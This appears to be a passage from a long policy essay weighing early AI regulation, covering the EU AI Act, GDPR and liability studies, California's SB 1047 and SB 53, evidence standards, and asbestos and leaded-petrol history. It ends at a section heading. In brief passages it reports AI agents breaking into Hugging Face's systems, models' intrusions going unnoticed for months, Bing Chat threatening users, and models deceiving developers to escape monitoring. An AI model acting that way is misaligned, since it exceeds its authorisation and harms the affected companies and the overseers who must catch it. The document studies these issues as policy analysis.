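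Few critics hold all five views. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the term *permissionless innovation* for the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that those technologies will do serious harm. ITIF, which published Castro and McLaughlin's 2019 report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, expects most innovations to bring benefits and only modest risks, but accepts guardrails where necessary. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) opposes general rules for AI and prefers rules for particular applications. The Trump administration objects to the cost of regulation and wants to win what it sees as an AI race.

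Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to regulation than the other critics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they support mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

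### Rules may aim at the wrong thing

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so it treated a program that screens job applicants as riskier than a spam filter. A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can screen applicants, filter spam and explain chemistry. Legislators had to add separate duties for such models before passing the act in 2024.

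AEI similarly objects to the method behind the act. It argues that regulators developed their risk-management frameworks for older "big data" systems, and that the frameworks suit language models poorly.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a rule can lock in the categories it uses. If a law classifies insurance as a high-risk field, the same duties may apply to a program that decides claims and to one that turns scanned forms into text. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated and human decisions also gives companies no reason to invent better ways of supervising AI. In the break-even calculation, such rules prevent only a small share of the harm (a low *e*) but still cost the full amount.

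The AI Act's history also supports a reply to the critics, since legislators found the gap and filled it before any of the act's duties applied. A government that waits until it understands a harm may pass its law much too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that California took until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours transparency first and stricter rules once there is evidence to support them. But he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which would leave little time to pass the stricter rules.

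Rules for particular applications also leave some risks uncovered. A hospital regulator can set standards for AI that reads scans, but a terrorist who asks a model about pathogens is not working in any regulated field. To make such misuse harder, a government has to act on the model, its release, or the materials the terrorist needs. AEI's approach therefore works better for AI in insurance than for the misuse of frontier models.

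### Benefits that people would lose

ITIF lists ten drawbacks of precaution, including slower and more expensive AI development, higher prices, fewer products to choose from and weaker economic growth. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that precaution has drawbacks even when the feared harm is a catastrophe, because AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help scientists develop a vaccine. The article still calls for government standards and for independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems.

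Both works mostly predict costs rather than measure them. Critics can point to measured effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that more than a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

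The loss of new apps matters because developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. Suppose a developer expects an app to earn $60,000 and cost $50,000. If the law adds $10,000 to the cost and takes $5,000 from the revenue, she won't build it. But her estimate may be wrong, and the app might have earned $1 million. In the data, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, whereas only the least popular apps would have disappeared if developers had perfect foresight. The economists estimate that in the long run the law reduces app use by 30.6% and consumers' gains from apps by 32%.

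These figures probably overstate the law's effect. The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, so unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison. Google was also tightening its own requirements and removing outdated and low-quality apps at about this time. Janßen and colleagues judged that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the departures. But Apple's store, which faced the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, little more than it had lost before.

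The economists' survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence of some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage.

The study does not put a value on privacy, so it can't show that the law did more harm than good. Apps collected less intrusive data afterwards, although this partly continued an earlier trend. The GDPR also addressed a harm that was already happening, so the study is evidence that a broad rule can be expensive, whether or not it comes early. A duty to test the few most capable AI models would directly affect far fewer developers, though delays and higher prices could spread to businesses that build on those models.

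### Large companies and open-weight developers

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of every size. If testing and legal advice cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half. Rules can therefore protect established companies from new competitors.

Exempting small companies doesn't solve the problem for open-weight developers. Townhall, a conservative American outlet, reports that members of Congress have shown interest in requiring "kill switches" for advanced AI, but even a large company can't switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model.

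Narayanan and Kapoor think concentration also makes society less safe. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies can build frontier models, only their researchers have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. But publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so restricting open-weight models may reduce one danger while increasing another.

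This argument became more prominent in 2026 because leading developers themselves asked for restraint. In September, Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety work could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported greater caution. Townhall describes all three as seeking a federal framework to slow the most advanced models. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

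Critics suspect these companies want to keep others out. Townhall argues that the rules they seek could create an oligopoly and crush open-source models, which it calls their most promising competitors. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, takes AI-powered hacking seriously but thinks a few companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

The companies asking for rules clearly stand to gain from them, but that doesn't show that the danger is false, and some of their restraint costs them money. Anthropic, for example, postponed its next model by two months. Even a costly delay doesn't prove that their concern is sincere, because a slowdown that everybody joins also preserves the leaders' lead. A proposed rule's content is a better guide than its backers' motives. A testing duty that applies only to the most capable models falls mainly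 on the companies asking for it, while a licence that every developer needs would mainly hurt newcomers.

*The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, concludes that warnings from participants in the race should inform public policy but not determine it. The columnist is sceptical of the extinction forecasts but would still require developers to show that people can measure, test and stop their systems, so this case for rules does not depend on trusting Amodei or Altman.

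### Existing law may be enough

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks the law on cyberattacks already works well and that governments mainly need to enforce it and adapt it to AI. OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems in July 2026, but in September he told a POLITICO event that he was not sure "we need to reinvent the wheel". He does want meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks, in proportion to the damage and the risk.

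Delangue has experienced the harm firsthand, but his company also depends on developers being free to publish models. His case was also unusually easy because OpenAI came forward, whereas penalties do little to deter criminals nobody can find.

AI can also make an old law ineffective without anyone breaking it. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives the example of government surveillance in an interview with Persuasion. The American government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can buy and analyse commercial data about people. Until recently it would have had to pay an analyst to follow one family's movements, which was seldom worthwhile. AI agents cut that cost almost to zero, so the government could watch far more people under the same law. Hacking law may face a similar problem if cheap attacks become too numerous to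 investigate.

For accidents and defective products, existing law largely means liability. Many critics prefer liability to rules made in advance, partly because they expect it not to hinder innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that it sometimes does.

Some critics studied medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for the implants and had far more money. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Other suppliers then feared being sued over any implant, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

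Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This difference makes it less likely that the decline was simply due to lower demand for implants.

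The suppliers themselves hardly suffered. Implants were a small part of DuPont's business, so it could leave the market and go on inventing polymers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The economists put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of fewer product failures. They published the study in a journal as Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*

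Liability doesn't usually have this effect. The two earlier large studies that Galasso and Luo cite found that greater liability raised research spending and patenting on average, because it rewards companies that make safer products. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) describes one of these studies, in which Galasso and Luo found 14% fewer medical device patents in states that had passed laws limiting liability. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo, found no slowdown in patenting after lawsuits over devices, and some evidence that companies responded by making safer ones.

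AI resembles the implant case more than it resembles the average case. Galasso and Luo expect trouble when a large supplier sells a general-purpose input to many small companies, the harm is hard to predict, and those companies would go bankrupt before paying for it. A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in much the same position as DuPont. If courts could hold it responsible for a medical start-up's mistakes, it might stop serving medical start-ups. Congress had to pass a law to correct the problem for implants, and did so eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy, so a mistake in liability law can also be slow to undo.

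### Rivals abroad will not stop

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). On this view, a country that restrains its own developers gives up the advantage and still faces the danger, because somebody else will build the same models. Some people who fear AI partly agree. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that slowing down to give people more time would probably be good if it were possible, but that without "a coordinated, global slowdown" companies will keep building the technology.

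The argument is weaker for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an accident with AI in a hospital or power station mostly harms the country that allowed it, so other countries have no reason to copy the carelessness. They compare this with nuclear technology, which had an arms race for weapons but not for power stations. A government can therefore set standards for AI in its own hospitals whatever China does.

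Rivalry matters more for hacking, biological misuse and military AI, whose effects cross borders. Even there, rivals may not be as determined as the argument assumes. DeepSeek, for example, has said it may withhold dangerous models from download. As in the earlier example of two countries, a government may also hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same and the advantage of going first is not too large. Contrary to Trump, Pachocki concludes that international coordination should be a top priority for governments.

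### AI as normal technology

Critics who reject early restrictions still have to explain what will protect people if a feared harm arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest answer in "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

Critics distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people learn to use the products. Only the last stage changes the economy much, and it is slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

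AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for warning the doctor. Such failures make hospitals cautious about using AI, which gives society time to adapt.

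The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to limit loss of control over AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals with disastrous results, a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. An asteroid posed such a risk early in 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research that might do the same for AI.

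In the meantime, they recommend *resilience*, or preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. Filters and staff training, for example, help against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI system wrote them. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen orders to help prevent biological attacks. Keeping powerful AI in few hands, which they call *nonproliferation*, fails all at once if someone steals the weights or finds a cheap way to train a similar model.

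These critics admit that the two kinds of protection can conflict. Encouraging open-weight models spreads defensive tools, but would make a superintelligent system harder to contain if anyone built one. They recommend encouraging such models cautiously and being ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found their view of the economy more convincing than their view of the dangers. Their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), stresses that their case on misuse never depended on slow adoption, since attackers can do harm without first reorganising a company. The case depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For instance, programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and they became mainly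 defensive tools even though anyone could download them.

This reply mostly clarifies their position, but it makes some concessions. They expect the transition to be rough for hospitals, schools and power grids, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification when it restricts companies that did not cause the harm or bypasses the normal legislative process. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the economic effects to take decades. He said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing because people have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

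The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control it without aligning it, and that governments can give speculative risks a low priority. The asteroid is relevant to the last claim because preparation would have required the years before 2032 if the measurements had confirmed a collision course. Early work on an unresolved risk can therefore be justified even if the risk later turns out to be zero.

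The incidents of July 2026, two months after the reply to Thompson, support both sides. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, as advocates of resilience would expect. But Anthropic overlooked some of its models' intrusions for months, and an owner can't switch off a misbehaving robot promptly unless someone notices what it has done.

Resilience also needs early action from governments. Hospitals have to repair their computers and laboratories have to screen orders before an attack, while people still dispute how likely one is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has been bad at this kind of work, and that even measures with support on both sides, such as transparency and auditing, had led to no concrete federal action by May 2026. They warn that a government that neglects resilience may later have to impose more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

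## How much evidence should a rule require?

Supporters and critics of early AI rules agree that governments should use evidence, but disagree about how much a government needs before it acts and whether a reporting duty requires as much evidence as a ban. Californian politicians argued over this in 2024 and 2025. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one bill on catastrophic AI risks and signed a milder one a year later.

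### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. No AI model had caused a harm of this kind. Developers would have had these main duties:

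- Before training a model, they had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy under their control.
- Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.
- They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.
- They had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

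A developer whose violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

The State Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress among the bill's opponents.

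One of the eight was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that developers' liability would depend on tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm, although no standard tests existed. She urged legislators to set the bill aside for further study. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom.

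The absence of casualties was weak evidence of safety, because there would be none yet if the danger came from models that nobody had built. The lack of reliable tests is a better objection to the ban on risky releases, since developers could not be sure they were complying, but a poor objection to the duty to test, which would have given them a reason to improve the tests.

Lofgren partly accepted this distinction. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) found no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time". But they welcomed its protection for whistleblowers and its public reporting requirements, which they thought would reveal the true risks of frontier models. To prevent biological and chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools that attackers need.

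Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large one. He was asking for evidence about which models are dangerous.

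In a reply published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had criticised it for going both too far and not far enough. Newsom expected some of the missing evidence to come from the US AI Safety Institute, but it had no power to make developers hand over models for testing.

### What changed in SB 53

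After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group, June 2025) recommends "trust but verify". The group drew on history, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. Simulations can provide evidence about harms that have not yet occurred, such as an attack that nobody has attempted. The recommendations included transparency, reporting of adverse events and thresholds that officials can adapt, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

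Wiener had already introduced a second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. After the report came out, legislators amended the bill to put the recommendations into law. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
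| **Safety plan** | Must be adequate to meet a duty of reasonable care | The developer decides what it contains, publishes it and must follow it |
| **Release** | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| **Ability to shut models down** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
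| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach". Legislators had weakened the bill by removing audits that would have started in 2030 and reducing the maximum fine from $10 million. The committee's earlier analysis notes that the experts had recommended third-party assessments, so the law requires less than they advised. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

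SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach under that provision. Another provision covers models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered any unrequested behaviour by a model that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which might well have included the breach. Near misses are some of the best evidence about harms that have not happened, and SB 53 lets developers keep many of them private.

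### The case for a high standard

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argue that governments should pursue "highly committal policy" only when there is strong evidence of the risks it addresses. A permanent ban on publishing model weights, for example, would be highly committal because it could end a whole way of doing business. If the fear behind the ban proved wrong, people would have lost a great deal with no benefit.

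Bommasani and his co-authors want researchers to list the risks, study how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances. A government with this blueprint could act faster when evidence arrived. It might decide now, for instance, to restrict the release of a model's weights if a trial shows that the model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen.

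In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. His condition is stricter than that of Bommasani and his co-authors, who reserve their high standard for burdensome commitments, because it would also block a new rule that imposes little burden.

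SB 1047 and SB 53 already exclude some harms that AI would not make more likely, such as harms from information people could easily find elsewhere. Casado wants researchers to measure the marginal risk before legislators write any such law, and measuring it can take a long time. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had.

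Bommasani and a larger group, including the leaders of California's expert group, stated their position more recently in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. A government following this advice would not simply wait for more research.

### A biased supply of evidence

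*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises both Casado and the 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors. It accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that a government relying only on the evidence already available will neglect some dangers.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also learn most about whatever is easiest to measure. They can readily detect openly hostile statements about a group of people, but a model trained to avoid these may still express subtler prejudice.

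Past success can mislead people about rare failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance (0.9^9) of nine successes in a row.

The bias may not always hide danger, since an alarming test can also make a company's model look powerful. But events in the summer of 2026 support the complaint about disclosure. Anthropic found three intrusions by its models only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records.

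Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A *substantive rule* limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and a *process rule* limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that ignorance may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules help produce the missing knowledge.

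SB 1047 contained both process rules and substantive ones. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up most of the bill's safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it, but the ban on risky releases was substantive. SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. The distinction also helps to answer Newsom's complaint about selecting models by size. If a size threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer fills in some unnecessary forms under a registration scheme, but the public may lose a useful product under a ban.

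### Fifteen measures that produce evidence

The 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend fall roughly into four groups:

- *Institutions*: governments set up bodies to study AI risks and evaluate models.
- *Documentation*: developers register frontier models and record their intended uses, computing power, security, risk assessments, plans for reducing risks and shutdown procedures.
- *Accountability*: independent assessors examine the models, developers report incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. The public can read redacted records, and courts can compare one developer's records with another's.
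- *Continuing practices*: developers monitor how people use their models after release and label AI-generated content.

By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only the first. SB 53 has since imposed at least six of them, in some form, on the largest developers in California.

Requiring companies to keep records matters partly because the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from doing so. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer reports a possible design fault by email, an opposing lawyer could later use the email in court. Liability may therefore make a company more careful but less willing to put its concerns in writing.

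A process rule, such as a reporting law, can be worth its cost before a substantive rule is. The earlier $10 billion rule would prevent half of a $200 billion harm, so it breaks even at a 10% probability. If the probability is 8%, the government should not adopt the rule, and its expected loss is $16 billion. If officials could learn in time whether the harm was coming, they would adopt the rule only when they needed it. The expected loss would then fall to $8.8 billion, which is 8% of the combined $10 billion cost of the rule and $100 billion of remaining harm. That knowledge is therefore worth $7.2 billion, and a reporting law with a one-in-four chance of providing it would be worth $1.8 billion.

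If the probability were only 0.1%, the same reporting law would be worth about $22 million. So a process rule also needs some evidence that the harm is possible, though much less than a substantive rule does.

### Are process rules cheap?

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their measures would burden developers by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding ones. This is a good reply for those three companies, but a weaker one for a smaller developer without a safety department. They also don't estimate the financial cost.

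The 15 measures also impose very different burdens. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent assessment may require weeks of expert work and access to valuable secrets. Tests can also cause damage, as happened in the breach of Hugging Face. A government that requires more hacking tests will also have to require safer ways of running them, which adds to the expense.

Some process rules limit conduct indirectly. If courts can compare developers' records, a company that takes fewer precautions than its rivals is more likely to lose a lawsuit, so it has a reason to copy their precautions. Casper and colleagues want this effect, but it means the rule burdens developers with more than paperwork. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published safety plans, which gives them a reason to promise very little, since that is the easiest way to avoid a fine.

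More documents do not necessarily give a government more useful evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed AI policies, describes the danger of *information capture*, in which regulated companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over an agency's decisions. An agency that receives thousands of pages from developers but has few engineers to read them could become more dependent on those developers. Process rules therefore need public spending on expertise, and their supporters should include that spending in the cost of the rules.

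Critics also worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not be protected from such information. The answer is persuasive, but it confirms that reporting could lead to stricter rules. In the calculation above, the reporting law is worth $1.8 billion only because the government might respond by adopting the $10 billion rule.

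### Does the comparison with tobacco fit?

Casper and colleagues also argue that companies have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how industry interests cast doubt on the science of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show how similar the language is, Casper and colleagues print a 1965 statement on tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action beside the congressional Democrats' letter on SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

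S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Similar language does not show that the evidence is similar. In 1965 the tobacco companies were disputing evidence of a harm already under way. Researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had died of lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused the disease. Nobody has died in an AI-assisted epidemic, so a person who says there is little direct evidence about one may be right.

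Global warming and the ozone layer are closer comparisons, because scientists predicted damage before they detected it, and the predictions led them to look for it. But those scientists could test the chemistry and physics behind their predictions. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. The tobacco comparison now fits hacking by AI agents better than epidemics or extinction, because such intrusions have occurred and the companies hold most of the records.

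Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not list industry ties held by five of the 17 people who wrote it, including Meta's vice president of AI research and the co-founders of several AI companies. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. This criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim that expensive commitments need strong evidence, which people without such ties also accept. The history of tobacco better supports the narrower conclusion that companies facing regulation should not both control the evidence and decide when there is enough of it.

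### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Bengio, calls the problem facing governments the *evidence dilemma*. According to the first full edition, published in January 2025, measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI's abilities advance suddenly.

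The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on timing. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. The report warns that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge's dilemma is similar, but he was mainly concerned that a technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it. The evidence dilemma would remain even if people could still change AI easily, because a new model may appear before researchers have finished studying the last one.

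Process rules ease this dilemma when faster reporting can reveal the danger. Incident reports help much less with a harm that has no early signs, such as a biological attack, although mandatory tests of the model might still give a warning.

### Matching the proof to the rule

The most widely shared answer is that a government should require more proof for a rule that costs more or is harder to reverse. This follows from the break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *H*), which rises with the rule's cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half of a $200 billion harm, and that the danger will pass in two years, once defences are ready. If the government repeals the rule then, the rule will have cost $2 billion, and the break-even probability is 2%. If the government can never repeal it, the total cost at a 5% discount rate is $20 billion, and the break-even probability is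 20%.

Bommasani and his co-authors accept the principle that more burdensome rules require more evidence, since they reserve their high standard for highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues accept much of it, since they allow that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules. Lofgren and Eshoo applied something like it to SB 1047, and Newsom did so in practice by vetoing that bill and signing SB 53. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification for less burdensome measures.

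Casado's position is harder to reconcile with the principle because he wants to understand marginal risk before regulators take any new approach. Taleb rejects the principle because he would restrict a technology that threatened ruin, however burdensome the restriction.

People who accept the principle can still disagree about a particular rule. SB 1047 would have banned a model's release only if that model posed an unreasonable risk, so Wiener could argue that the bill required evidence about each model before restricting it. Lofgren's best reply was that nobody yet had good enough tests to provide that evidence, so developers might withhold safe models for fear of being wrong.

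## What happened when earlier technologies were regulated early or late?

Governments have often had to decide whether to regulate a technology before they had firm evidence of harm, and the results of some of those decisions are now known. Supporters of early AI rules usually cite asbestos and leaded petrol, which governments allowed for decades after the first warnings. Critics cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where they think caution has caused deaths.

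### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The best-known collection of case studies on late regulation is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, officials in some of these cases faced scientific uncertainty or were surprised, and in others they ignored clear evidence.

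Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. Britain first limited the dust in factories in 1931. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned white asbestos, the last type in common use, in 1999.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the agency's 2001 volume, a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. The year 1965 is a fairer starting point for judging officials than 1898, when the evidence was limited to a few sick workers and asbestos was a valuable protection against fire. But even a prompt ban could not have helped people who had already inhaled the fibres, because mesothelioma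 usually appears decades after exposure.

With leaded petrol, the warning came before most people had been exposed. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the additive died the next year. In 1925 the US Surgeon General held a one-day hearing where many experts warned of the likely effects on health, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee cautioned that longer exposure might cause less obvious disease, but it found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

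Like any short pilot, the committee's study could not detect a harm that builds up over years. Later research did not make up for this. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how the industry ignored early warnings and, as profits grew, funded scientists who were willing to support it. Between 1930 and 1976, 90% of American petrol contained lead.

The main political reason the United States finally began to remove lead from petrol was that carmakers needed catalytic converters to comply with the 1970 Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium's account, the Environmental Protection Agency also issued rules on health grounds, partly because it feared that somebody would invent a converter without platinum. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that Americans' blood-lead levels then fell closely in step with the use of lead in petrol. Europe phased out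 leaded petrol mostly between 1998 and 2005.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points, a loss that is hard to notice in any one child but adds up to 824 million points across the population.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

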